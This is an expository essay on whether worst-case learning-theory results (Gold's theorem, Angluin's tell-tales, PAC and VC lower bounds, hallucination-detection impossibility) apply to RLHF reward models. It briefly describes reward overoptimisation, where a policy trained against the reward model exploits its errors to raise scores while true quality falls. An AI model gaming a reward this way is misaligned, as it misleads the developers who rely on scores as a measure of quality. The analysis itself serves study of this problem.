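# Whether worst-case learnability theorems bear on practical reward models

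## What reward models learn and what worst-case theorems claim

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers train it on a large set of human choices to give higher scores to the responses people prefer, then use the scores to train a second network, usually a chatbot. Learning theory, a branch of computer science, studies what a learner can recover from examples and how many examples it needs. Some of its best-known theorems show that no learner can recover every target in certain collections, or that no learner can do so from few examples, when the data or the target may be as unfavourable as the theorem's assumptions allow. Nobody designed the human choices behind a chatbot to be unfavourable, so people dispute whether these worst-case theorems bear on reward models.

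### From a human choice to a score

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The RLHF Book, an online textbook, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

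Reward models are trained on a preference dataset, which contains many prompts, each with two or more responses and a record of which one somebody preferred. Lambert gives a typical pair in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response is that the cause is Rayleigh scattering, in which molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other is that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the Rayleigh answer, and the dataset records that choice. In its simplest form, the dataset does not record how much better the answer was, or why.

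Such records are not ground truth, unlike the answers in a mathematics dataset. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that annotators judge under time pressure and particular instructions, that two reasonable annotators may disagree, and that an annotator may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. The target, meaning the true function that the learner is meant to recover, is what people would approve and how much, but the data record only what some people picked under those conditions.

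Getting from picks to scores takes a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for pairwise comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the chance that a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 at $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. A neural network can output negative numbers, so one writes $p = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_1}$ then gives, for a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$,

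$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the Rayleigh answer a score of 1.2 and the vague answer 0.2. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the Rayleigh answer will win about 73% of the time. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction.

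Training adjusts the network to lower the log loss, averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

With the scores above, the loss is about 0.31 if the annotator chose the Rayleigh answer and about 1.31 if they chose the vague one. The slope of the loss determines how strongly each record pushes on the gap between the two scores. At a gap of 1, each choice of the Rayleigh answer widens the gap with a force of 0.27, and each choice of the vague answer narrows it with a force of 0.73. These forces cancel when 73 of every 100 annotators choose the Rayleigh answer. The method therefore still works when annotators disagree, because the fitted gap reflects the proportion who chose each answer.

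*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. A raw score is therefore not an absolute measure, and adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Learning theorists call this non-identifiability, meaning that two different functions produce the same data, so no amount of data can tell them apart. It is harmless here because the ranking of the responses to that prompt also stays the same, but it can be harmful in other cases.

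Developers usually build the reward model from the instruction-following language model produced in the previous step. They add a small linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the response into one number, then train on the preference data for a single pass, since more passes risk overfitting. The reward model therefore starts with what the language model learned from its training text. This prior learning supplies an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well.

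Then comes the policy, the language model that writes the responses. Developers train the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The expectation is the average score of the policy's own responses. The KL term measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, normally the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Developers include the penalty because the score is only a proxy for quality, and optimising it too hard leads to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

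### For every learner, or for this target?

In these theorems, a learner is any procedure that turns examples into a guess about the target, and the hypothesis class is the set of candidate targets. In a typical negative theorem, for every learner $A$ there is a target $f$ in the class and a data source $D$ on which that learner fails ($\forall A\, \exists (f,D)$). Readers can easily mistake this for the much stronger claim that there is one target and one data source on which every learner fails ($\exists (f,D)\, \forall A$).

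*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a small example of a worst-case argument. The target is either the set of all strings or the set of strings of even length. An adversary, the theorist's name for whoever picks the target and the examples, shows the learner a thousand different strings of even length and asks which set is the target. If the learner answers "even only", the adversary declares that the target was all strings. If the learner answers "all", the adversary declares that it was only the even-length strings. Both targets fit the thousand examples, and both would fit a million. So for every learner and every number of examples fixed in advance, there is a target that the learner gets wrong after seeing that many examples.

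But some learner succeeds on each of the two targets. A learner that always answers "even only" is right from the first string if the target is the even strings. Likewise, for any other single target, a procedure that ignores the data and always outputs that target is right. Theorems of this kind need a class with at least two members, because the difficulty lies in not knowing which member is the target.

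For reward models, the two candidates might be "people approve answers that are true" and "people approve answers that sound true". If every approved answer in the dataset both was true and sounded true, some learner will guess the right candidate, but we can't tell from the data which learner that is.

### What the learner sees, and what counts as success

A presentation is the sequence of examples the learner receives. E. Mark Gold, who founded this line of work in 1967, let the adversary choose it almost freely. The sequence may contain only strings of the language being learned and must include each of them at least once. The learner has to succeed on every such sequence, "no matter how bizarre or misleading", as *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* puts it.

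Positive-only data contain only approved examples. If the learner guesses a set that contains the whole target and more, no positive example will ever contradict that guess. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) uses this point to explain why such data are weak. Labelled data mark each example as approved or disapproved, so a disapproved example will eventually contradict a guess that is too broad. A pairwise comparison fits neither description exactly, because the annotator only judged one response worse than the other, and both may have been good or both bad.

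Gold's standard of success is identification in the limit. The learner names a candidate after each example, and it succeeds if, from some finite step onward, its answer is correct and never changes. It gets no feedback on its guesses, has no deadline, and need not know when it has reached that step. In the even-length example, a learner meets this standard by answering "even only" until an odd string appears, then switching permanently. Gold showed that for some quite simple collections, no learner can identify every member from positive examples alone, but that adding examples labelled as bad can make this possible. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) interpret a modern version of that contrast as theoretical support for RLHF.

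The other standard is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner sees independent random draws from a probability distribution, each with its correct label, rather than a hand-picked sequence. It does not have to be exactly right, but with high probability it must achieve a small error on fresh draws from the same distribution. PAC learning is still worst-case in one respect. Its guarantees are distribution-free, meaning that the same number of examples must suffice for every distribution the class allows. A PAC lower bound accordingly states that for every learner there is some distribution on which the learner needs at least a given number of examples.

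PAC theorems carry a further quantifier, over the number of examples, which is easy to miss. As Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, observe, the worst distribution may change with the sample size. With a hundred examples the learner faces one hard distribution, and with ten thousand it faces another, chosen to be hard for ten thousand. A developer's data source does not normally behave like that. It stays put while she collects more. Bousquet and colleagues therefore study what they call universal learning, in which the distribution comes first. If $R(n)$ is a rate at which error shrinks as the number of examples $n$ grows, the two kinds of guarantee for a given learner compare as follows:

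- PAC: there are constants $C, c$ such that for every distribution and every $n$, the expected error is at most $C\,R(cn)$.
- Universal: for every distribution there are constants $C, c$ such that for every $n$, the expected error is at most $C\,R(cn)$.

*Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) remarks that the only change is the order of the first two clauses. This change has large effects on negative results. A theorist proving a PAC lower bound can choose a different bad distribution for each sample size $n$. A universal lower bound requires, for each learner, a single distribution that stays bad at infinitely many sample sizes, though that distribution can depend on the learner. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) calls a universal lower bound significantly stronger and harder to establish.

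### The two arguments

One side holds that the theorems have no bearing on real reward models. Call this the silence argument.

1. The theorems allow the most misleading data that their rules permit, and nobody arranges preference data to mislead a reward model. Bousquet and colleagues report it as a key criticism of PAC theory that real-world data are "rarely worst-case", and *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) repeats the point, adding that in practice the distribution is typically fixed. The assumption under attack is adversarial data.
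2. Gold's standard demands the exact target, while a reward model that ranks most pairs correctly may be good enough. Weaker goals can be far easier. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a learner can always come to produce new valid strings from positive-only data, even where it can never settle on which language they belong to, and *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) asks whether relaxed versions of identification escape Gold's negative results as well. The assumption under attack is exact targets.
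3. The theorems count a failure on any target in the class, however strange. A network that has already trained on a vast amount of human writing does not treat all candidates alike, and it may lean towards the ones that describe people. The assumption under attack is the absence of useful inductive bias.
4. A theorem gives no information about a case outside its assumptions.
5. So the theorems are silent about reward models.

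The premises affect the theorems differently. Premise 2 does not weaken PAC lower bounds, which already allow for error. Premise 1 has a different meaning for Gold's theorem, where an adversary picks the sequence of examples, than for PAC bounds, where the adversary picks only the distribution from which examples are randomly drawn. If the argument shows that the theorems have no bearing on practical reward models, it removes one reason to expect those models to fail, but it gives no reason to expect them to succeed.

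The opposing case, the survival argument, takes the same three assumptions in turn and then adds a fourth consideration.

1. Put random data in place of adversarial data and parts of the negative results remain. Karbasi and colleagues say that theirs carry over to data that come from a random process. Bousquet and colleagues find classes for which, even with the distribution fixed first, nobody can promise any particular rate of learning. This answers the premise about adversarial data.
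2. Accept approximate success and lower bounds remain, because the PAC standard already accepts it. Where two very different targets would lead annotators to make the same choices, the learner's error may not even be small. This answers the premise about exact targets.
3. An inductive bias helps on the targets it favours and hurts on their rivals. To rely on it, somebody has to show that pretraining favours what people actually approve over everything else that fits the same comparisons. This answers the premise about inductive bias.
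4. Optimisation brings the worst case back. Developers fit the reward model to comparisons between one policy's responses and then use it to score a policy that moves steadily away from them, a mismatch that *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as the source of overoptimisation. The training raises whatever scores highest, errors included. This premise concerns adversarial data again, but at the point where developers use the reward model.
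5. So the theorems, or at least parts of them, still bear on reward models.

Premise 4 could hold even if the first three were false. A reward model might learn from ordinary data, reach adequate average accuracy, and have a helpful bias, yet still give a high score to some rare bad response that no annotator saw. The question then is how likely the policy is to find that response during training.

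## Gold's theorem, and what labelled bad examples change

Gold's 1967 theorem is the oldest negative result in the dispute, and its proof gives a short procedure for misleading any learner. Gold studied languages, which he defined as sets of strings. For a reward model, the set would be the responses people approve of. The proof does not depend on what the strings are, so positive integers can stand in for them.

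### The rules of the game

The class of possible targets is a list $L_1, L_2, L_3, \dots$, which may be infinite. The adversary picks a target $K$ from the list and a complete positive-only presentation $w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots$ of $K$, which Gold calls a text. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) point out in their survey, *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, that a text may use any order and any number of repetitions, and that it need not be something a computer program could generate.

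After each $w_t$ the learner outputs an index $i_t$, which means "I guess that the target is $L_{i_t}$". In symbols, the learner identifies the class in the limit if for every $K$ in the class, and every text for $K$, there is a step $t^*$ such that

$$i_t = i_{t^*} \quad\text{and}\quad L_{i_t} = K \qquad \text{for all } t \ge t^*.$$

The step $t^*$ may depend on the target and on the text.

### How the adversary delays the learner for ever

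The finite sets of positive integers are an easy class to learn. The learner guesses exactly the set of numbers it has seen so far. If the target is $\{3, 8, 20\}$, the guess is right once all three numbers have appeared, and it never changes after that.

Now add one infinite set to the class, say the set $\mathbb{N}$ of all positive integers. Gold proved that no learner can identify this larger class from positive-only data. Suppose, for contradiction, that some learner $A$ can. The adversary builds a sequence while watching what $A$ guesses:

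1. The adversary shows 1, again and again. The sequence 1, 1, 1, … is a text for $\{1\}$, so $A$ must guess $\{1\}$ after finitely many steps. The adversary waits until it does.
2. Then the adversary shows 2, again and again. The 1s so far, followed by endless 2s, would be a text for $\{1, 2\}$, so $A$ must at some point guess $\{1, 2\}$. The adversary waits for that too.
3. Then the adversary shows 3 until $A$ guesses $\{1, 2, 3\}$, then 4, and so on through the integers.

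Each wait is finite because, by assumption, $A$ succeeds on every finite set. The adversary therefore eventually presents every positive integer, so the whole sequence is a text for $\mathbb{N}$. On that text $A$ guesses $\{1\}$, later $\{1,2\}$, later $\{1,2,3\}$, and so on. It never settles on $\mathbb{N}$, which contradicts the assumption that it identifies every set in the class.

The same argument works for any other infinite set, with its members in place of 1, 2, 3. It also rules out behaviourally correct learning, because on this text $A$ keeps returning to wrong sets. That standard is slightly weaker and lets the learner alternate for ever between different descriptions of the right set.

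A bolder learner might guess $\mathbb{N}$ once it has seen every number from 1 to 10,000. It would then succeed on this particular sequence. But if the target is the finite set $\{1, \dots, 10{,}000\}$, it will still guess $\mathbb{N}$, and no positive example will ever contradict the guess. Raising the threshold to a million only moves the failure to a larger finite set, so the bolder learner avoids the cautious learner's failure on the infinite set but still fails on some finite set.

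Many familiar classes contain the class in the theorem, though it may look contrived. The regular languages, the sets of strings that simple pattern-matching programs can recognise, include every finite set and many infinite ones. So do the context-free languages, which linguists and programmers use to describe nested grammatical structure. Lange and colleagues remark that one may find the result disappointing for this reason.

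The proof relies on a powerful adversary, which must know how $A$ will react and be able to repeat an example for as long as $A$ takes to respond. Nobody collects preference data that way, so it would take a separate argument to show whether the difficulty persists with randomly drawn examples.

### Angluin's tell-tale condition

In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact line between the classes that a learner can identify from positive-only data and those it cannot. Every set $L_i$ in the class must have a tell-tale, which is a finite subset $T_i \subseteq L_i$ such that, for every $L_j$ in the class,

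$$T_i \subseteq L_j \;\Longrightarrow\; L_j \text{ is not a proper subset of } L_i.$$

Once the whole tell-tale has appeared, the learner can guess $L_i$ without the risk that the true target is a smaller candidate contained in $L_i$. In Gold's class, $\mathbb{N}$ has no tell-tale, because every finite set $T$ of natural numbers is itself a member of the class and is smaller than $\mathbb{N}$.

Lange and colleagues sketch why every identifiable class must have tell-tales. If a learner identifies $L_i$, then some finite sequence of members of $L_i$ must lead it to guess $L_i$ and keep that guess whatever further members arrive. Otherwise, the adversary could always find more members that change the learner's guess. It could alternate between forcing a change and showing the next member not yet shown, producing a text for $L_i$ on which the learner never settles.

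The strings in that locking sequence form a tell-tale. If a smaller candidate $L_j$ contained all of them, the adversary could choose $L_j$ as the target and open with the locking sequence. The learner would then guess $L_i$ and never change its guess, since everything in $L_j$ is also in $L_i$.

Conversely, a learner can succeed if every language on the list has a tell-tale. It guesses the first $L_i$ that contains everything seen so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. A candidate that lacks some member of $K$ is ruled out when that member appears. A candidate strictly larger than $K$ never qualifies, because by definition its tell-tale cannot fit inside $K$. The learner therefore settles on $K$. If the learner has to be a computer program, it also needs a procedure that lists the members of each tell-tale. Lange and colleagues note that this procedure need not signal when the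 list is complete.

The sets $L_i = \{i, 2i, 3i, \dots\}$, one for each positive integer $i$, form an infinite class that passes the test. For example, $L_2$ is the set of positive even numbers. The single number $i$ is a tell-tale for $L_i$. If $L_j$ contains $i$, then $j$ divides $i$, so $L_j$ contains every multiple of $i$ and cannot be a proper subset of $L_i$.

The learner here can guess the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. Suppose the target is the multiples of 6 and the text begins 60, 36, 90. The guess goes from 60 to 12 to 6, and stays there. In general, the greatest common divisor is always a multiple of the true $i$, and it equals $i$ at the latest when $i$ appears. The adversary can delay the correct guess, but it can force only finitely many changes, because each change removes at least one prime factor from the guess. Since 60 has four prime factors (2, 2,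 3 and 5), a learner whose first example is 60 can change its guess at most four times.

Angluin also gave a simpler sufficient condition, finite thickness, which requires that each string belong to only finitely many sets in the class. This condition explains the contrast with Gold's class. The number 60 belongs to exactly twelve sets of multiples, one for each of its divisors, so a single example cuts an infinite list of candidates to twelve. In Gold's class, 60 belongs to infinitely many finite sets as well as to $\mathbb{N}$, and infinitely many candidates remain after any number of examples.

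Whether positive-only data suffice therefore depends on the class of candidate rules, which someone would have to specify for human approval. Gold's argument applies if the class includes the rule "approve everything in this list and nothing else" for every possible finite list, along with at least one rule that approves infinitely many items. It may not apply to a more structured class.

### What a bad label adds

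The learner would fail on the multiples if it used the more obvious strategy of guessing the first candidate on the list that is consistent with the data. $L_1$ contains every positive integer, so it is consistent with every text, and the learner would guess $L_1$ forever even if the target were $L_6$.

Labelled data repair exactly this fault. Gold considered a second kind of presentation, the informant, in which every string there is appears at some point with a correct label, good or bad. Under an informant, the simple strategy identifies every countable class, meaning every class whose members one can write in a list:

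1. Let $L_z$ be the first set on the list that equals the target $K$.
2. Each earlier set $L_1, \dots, L_{z-1}$ differs from $K$, so for each there is at least one string on which it disagrees with $K$. Either $K$ contains the string and the candidate does not, or the other way round.
3. Every string appears with its label sooner or later, so each earlier candidate eventually meets a label that contradicts it. From then on it is out.
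4. There are only $z-1$ earlier candidates. After finitely many steps all of them are out, and the learner guesses $L_z$ from then on.

In the multiples example, the label "1: bad" eliminates $L_1$. In Gold's class, the learner can guess $\mathbb{N}$ until the first bad label arrives, and after that guess the finite set of good numbers seen so far. The adversary can no longer present $\{1\}$ forever while leaving $\mathbb{N}$ possible, because presenting $\{1\}$ correctly requires labelling another number bad at some point, which rules out $\mathbb{N}$.

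Countability is a mild requirement. The sets that computer programs can recognise form a countable class, because one can list all programs. The class of all subsets of $\mathbb{N}$ is uncountable and cannot be learned even with labels. A learner makes one guess for each finite sequence of labelled examples, and there are only countably many such sequences, so it never guesses most of the subsets.

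### Detecting wrong outputs

Karbasi and colleagues carry these results over to language models. They let $K$ be the set of true statements and $G$ the set of statements that a given language model can output. A hallucination is a member of $G$ outside $K$. At each step a detector receives one more true statement and can check whether each of finitely many strings is in $G$. It then outputs 1 for "no hallucinations" or 0 for "hallucinations". It succeeds if, for every $K$ in the class, every text for $K$ and every set $G$ of statements, its output is correct from some step onward.

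Their first theorem is that such a detector exists for a class if and only if a learner can identify that class in the limit. So detecting hallucinations from true statements alone is exactly as hard as Gold's problem.

A detector can run an identifier and test $G$ against the identifier's current guess. At step $t$, the detector checks the first $t$ strings in a fixed list of all strings and outputs 0 if any of them is in $G$ but not in the guess. Once the guess has settled on $K$, a language model that generates no false statements always passes. If $G$ contains a false statement, the check reaches it after finitely many steps, because every string appears somewhere in the list.

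The other direction uses a detector to find $K$. The text eventually rules out any candidate that lacks a member of $K$, but no positive example rules out a candidate that contains all of $K$ and more. Karbasi and colleagues therefore run the detector on each candidate as if it were a language model. A candidate larger than $K$ contains something false, so the detector eventually outputs 0 for it. Their learner guesses the first candidate that fits the text and that the detector currently passes. After finitely many steps, every candidate listed before $K$ has failed one of these two tests, and the guess stays on $K$.

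For the multiples of $i$ this means that detection is possible. If the target is the multiples of 6 and $G$ is the multiples of 4, the greatest common divisor settles on 6, the check finds that 4 is in $G$, and the detector outputs 0. (An example in the paper suggests otherwise for this class, which conflicts with the tell-tale condition the paper itself quotes. The theorems do not depend on it.)

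Their second theorem concerns labelled data, where every statement eventually appears with a correct label, true or false. With such data, a very simple detector exists for every countable class. At each step, it outputs 0 if any statement labelled "false" so far is in $G$, and 1 otherwise. If $G$ contains nothing false, the output is always 1, which is correct. If $G$ contains a false statement, that statement eventually appears with its label, and the output is 0 from then on.

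*On the Limits of Language Generation* contains a related result about generating statements, which is easier than identification unless full coverage is required. For most classes, a broad family of language models cannot learn from positive examples alone both to avoid false statements and to cover all the true ones they have not seen. With negative examples, this becomes possible for every countable class. The paper suggests that feedback after pretraining, which encodes negative examples, "can be crucial" in reducing hallucinations. Karbasi and colleagues go further, calling negative examples fundamentally necessary for automated hallucination detection, and they count RLHF among the methods their theorems support.

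Negative examples are necessary for classes without tell-tales, but calling them necessary in general goes too far, since a detector for the multiples needs none. Extending the claim from labelled data to RLHF is a larger step than that generalization.

### From complete labels to a preference dataset

Karbasi and colleagues acknowledge that their setting is simplified. Every statement is plainly true or plainly false, the data contain no errors, there are no prompts, and the detector has unlimited computing power. They argue that practice is harder, so an impossibility in the simple setting is strong evidence of difficulty in the real one. That is a good defence of the simplifications for their first theorem but not for their second, because detection that is possible under easy conditions may still be impossible under the harder conditions that developers face. RLHF departs from the easy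 conditions in at least three ways.

The plainest difference between the theorem's setting and reward model training is coverage. The proof relies on every string receiving a label. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word-pieces from which it builds text) has $10^{5000}$ possible responses of exactly 1,000 tokens, while a dataset of a million comparisons contains at most two million responses. For any finite set of labels, many candidates agree on every labelled response and disagree about the rest, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over another.

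The detector in the second theorem also does not use responses outside the dataset. It only looks up labels, so it outputs 1 for a language model whose false statements are all unlabelled. Developers build reward models to score responses that nobody has judged. Any success reward models have at this comes from generalisation, which the theorem's proof does not involve.

The theoretical support for RLHF rests on a contrast between positive-only and labelled data, which disappears if there are only finitely many strings. A learner can then identify every class from positive-only data by waiting until all the good strings have appeared. So anyone who dismisses the infinite setting because real responses have a maximum length, and are therefore finite in number, also gives up this support. Perhaps the fairest reading is that the infinite setting isolates a real asymmetry between the two kinds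 of data, since only a bad label can refute a guess that is too broad. That asymmetry matters at any scale, but it gives no guarantee for a dataset of a particular size.

The learner that guesses the first consistent candidate permanently rejects a candidate after a single contradiction, so one wrong label can eliminate the true target. One wrong label can also break the detector. If an annotator marks a true statement as false, and the language model can output that statement, the detector reports hallucinations forever. Karbasi and colleagues leave noisy negative examples as an open problem.

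Reward models are much more tolerant of errors than this, because training with log loss fits them to the proportion of annotators who chose each answer. But this tolerance depends on the annotators' errors averaging out. If most annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, adding more annotators of the same kind will only reinforce the reward model's wrong ranking.

### Two bad answers

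The third departure would remain even with perfect annotators and unlimited data: a comparison does not establish that either response is acceptable.

Take the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" and two responses, "Sydney" and "Vienna". Both are wrong. Suppose 88 of every 100 annotators choose "Sydney", perhaps because it is at least in the right country. In the Bradley-Terry model this corresponds to a gap of about 2 between the scores, since $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. Suppose also that developers want to read a score above 0 as "acceptable". Then all of the following reward functions fit the choices equally well:

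| Score for "Sydney" | Score for "Vienna" | Predicted share choosing "Sydney" | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 88% | neither |
| 1 | −1 | 88% | "Sydney" |
| 3 | 1 | 88% | both |

More comparisons between these two answers would measure the gap more precisely but leave the last column as uncertain as before. Comparing every possible response to the prompt with every other would not help either, because comparisons fix a Bradley-Terry reward only up to an added constant $c(x)$ for each prompt. With complete data "Canberra" would rank first, but that would not establish that it is right, because some response would also rank first for a question that every available response gets wrong.

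In this respect comparisons carry less information than Gold's positive-only data. A complete text determines its target, which is the set of strings that occur in it, but the learner only ever sees a beginning. With comparisons, even the complete infinite record leaves the set of acceptable answers open, so no learner could identify that set from the choices alone, whether or not an adversary is involved. A trained network does assign a definite score to each answer, but the level of the scores for a given prompt comes from the network's starting point and its inductive bias.

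This makes no difference when developers use the scores to train a policy. Replacing $r$ by $r + c$ changes the objective by the average of $c(x)$ over the prompts. The policy does not choose the prompts, so the best policy stays the same. But the change matters a great deal for detection, where the decision to show an answer, withhold it or send it to a human for checking depends on whether the answer is good enough. It also matters for any comparison of scores across different prompts.

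The second theorem of Karbasi and colleagues is therefore a poor explanation of RLHF, even if RLHF does reduce false statements. The theorem describes a mechanism in which somebody marks each false statement as false, whereas RLHF relies on annotators ranking the answers they are shown. If they are asked for Australia's capital and choose "Canberra" over "Sydney", training pushes the policy towards the true answer. If they only ever saw "Sydney" and "Vienna", the same procedure would push the policy towards "Sydney".

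A developer could try to close the gap by treating every chosen response as a good example and every rejected one as bad. In this case, that would label "Sydney" as a correct answer. If both answers were good, it would label one of them as bad.

### Feedback that comes closer to labels

Other kinds of feedback do record a judgement about a single answer. The table shows what each would contain for the wrong answer "Sydney" and how it still differs from Gold's labels. None of them provides coverage, so the table lists only the other differences.

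| Feedback | Typical record | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | "Sydney" beat "Vienna" | No line between acceptable and unacceptable |
| Rating | "Sydney" got 2 out of 5 | Developers must choose a cut-off, and raters use the scale differently |
| Thumbs down | A user disliked "Sydney" | Many users never vote, and a user who believes the answer may vote it up |
| Correctness label | "Sydney" is wrong | Somebody must be able to check the answer |

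Correctness labels come closest. If the question has a known answer, or a program can test the response, the label is absolute and errors should be fairly rare. But the target is narrower, because "correct" leaves out tone, usefulness and much else that people care about. Ratings and thumbs up or down cover more of what people approve of, but depend more on who gives them. A missing thumbs down is weak evidence of approval, since the user may have just closed the window.

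The evidence that Karbasi and colleagues cite fits this ordering. Two of the works they cite use correctness labels. Azaria and Mitchell train a classifier on a language model's internal states, using sentences marked correct or incorrect, and Niu and others train language models on text with hallucinations annotated. When Karbasi and colleagues mention RLHF as a method that exploits negative examples, they cite DeepMind's AlphaProof and a paper on formal mathematical reasoning. A program can check whether a formal proof is valid, so this setting is about as close to Gold's informant as practice gets and rather far from a person choosing between two chatbot answers.

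Developers can also make comparisons more like labels, for example by giving annotators two more options, "both good" and "both bad". If annotators use these options consistently, choosing one answer over the other implies that the winner is acceptable and the loser is not, so every comparison yields two labels. If "both bad" were the only added option, choosing one answer would show that the winner is acceptable but not whether the loser is.

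Another way is to include a fixed reference response, such as "I don't know", in the comparisons for each prompt. If people regard that response as exactly on the line, developers can set its score to 0, which removes the freedom to add $c(x)$. An answer that beats the reference more than half the time is then above the line, and "Sydney" would presumably lose to the reference. This method assumes that the reference is equally acceptable for every prompt, but "I don't know" is a reasonable response to an obscure historical question and a poor one to a request for a birthday poem.

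The points above concern what a single record can establish, and they don't determine how many records a learner needs. Karbasi and colleagues list the number of negative examples required for reliable detection as an open question. Identification in the limit cannot answer it, because the definition lets the adversary make $t^*$ arbitrarily large.

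## Lower bounds on how many examples or comparisons are needed

PAC theory bounds the number of examples a learner needs, whereas Gold's standard requires only that the learner succeed after finitely many steps. The bound depends mainly on how rich the hypothesis class is, which is usually measured by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension.

### VC dimension

Suppose people approve of a response if its length falls between two limits, and the learner does not know the limits. Each candidate target is then an interval of word counts. Take responses of 50 and 200 words. The interval from 40 to 300 contains both lengths, 40 to 100 contains only 50, 100 to 300 contains only 200, and 300 to 400 contains neither. These intervals give all four possible labelings of the two responses, so the class of intervals shatters them.

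No three lengths work. Any interval that contains 50 and 800 also contains 200, so no candidate produces the labels good, bad, good.

The VC dimension of a class $H$ is the size of the largest set that it shatters:

$$\mathrm{VC}(H) = \max\{\,|S| : \text{each of the } 2^{|S|} \text{ labellings of } S \text{ agrees with some } h \in H\,\}.$$

Intervals have VC dimension 2. Linear rules with $k$ adjustable weights and no constant term have VC dimension $k$, but VC dimension does not equal the number of parameters in general. The rule "approve the number $x$ if $\sin(ax) > 0$" has one parameter, $a$, and infinite VC dimension, because a large enough $a$ makes the wave oscillate fast enough to fit any labels on arbitrarily many suitably chosen points.

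For a reward model, an item is a prompt with two responses, the label is the preferred response, and a hypothesis is any rule for predicting the label.

### The lower bound and its proof

Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, showed in 1989 that the number of examples must grow at least like $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, $\varepsilon$ is the error the learner may make on fresh examples, and $\delta$ is the chance that it misses this goal. The bound is distribution-free. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) gives the constants, which hold for $\varepsilon \le 1/8$ and $\delta \le 1/100$:

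$$m \;\ge\; \max\left\{\frac{d-1}{32\,\varepsilon},\; \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right\}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$ the right-hand term is about 41, so it matters only for very small classes. The left-hand term does the damage. To prove a bound of that form, one builds a distribution with many rare items, as *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) does for a class of VC dimension $d+1$:

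1. Pick $d+1$ items that the class shatters. Give one of them probability $1-4\varepsilon$ and each of the others probability $4\varepsilon/d$.
2. Flip a fair coin for the label of each rare item. Whatever the coins show, some target in the class agrees with them, because the class shatters the items.
3. Show the learner $m$ random examples with correct labels. Any given rare item is missing from all of them with probability $(1-4\varepsilon/d)^m \approx e^{-4\varepsilon m/d}$.
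4. The label of one rare item carries no information about the label of another. On a missing item, every learner is wrong half the time.
5. The rare items have total probability $4\varepsilon$, so the expected error is at least about $2\varepsilon\, e^{-4\varepsilon m/d}$. Getting this down to $\varepsilon$ takes roughly $0.17\,d/\varepsilon$ examples.

(The quantum paper uses the same distribution but replaces steps 3 to 5 with a calculation of how much information the examples carry about the coins.) Since the learner does this badly on average over the coin flips, it must do at least this badly on at least one set of labels.

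Suppose there are 1,000 rare items and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. After 1,000 examples, the probability that a given rare item has not appeared is 0.67, and the expected error is at least 13%. After 10,000 examples, the lower bound on expected error is 0.4%. Any one distribution of this kind quickly becomes easier to learn as the number of examples grows, so the worst distribution changes with the sample size.

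The draws are random and every label is correct, so the difficulty comes from step 4, where the rare labels are unrelated. If the rare items were all factual questions and people always preferred the true answer, a learner with this assumption built in would label the missing items correctly, and the proof would fail.

### The number for an 8-billion-parameter reward model

Take a reward model with 8 billion parameters, suppose that its VC dimension is about the same, and ask for an error of at most 10%. The bound is

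$$\frac{8\times 10^9 - 1}{32 \times 0.1} \approx 2.5 \text{ billion comparisons}.$$

Devroye and Lugosi (1995) improve the coefficient by a factor of 8/3, which raises this to about 6.7 billion.

Preference datasets are far smaller than that. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) say in *Position* that RLHF pipelines typically use 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons. This seems low, since some public datasets are much larger, but even a million comparisons would be too few by a factor of 2,500.

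The mismatch refutes the claim that a million comparisons guarantee 90% accuracy for any prompts and any pattern of approval the network can represent. It does not show that a reward model trained on a million comparisons gets more than 10% of new ones wrong. Developers can measure that error rate by holding some comparisons out of training. About 2,000 of them are enough to estimate accuracy to within roughly two percentage points, whatever the network's VC dimension. A low measured error would not contradict the theorem. It would show that these prompts and annotators are not among the hard cases for the network, but not why, or whether the same will hold for other kinds of prompts.

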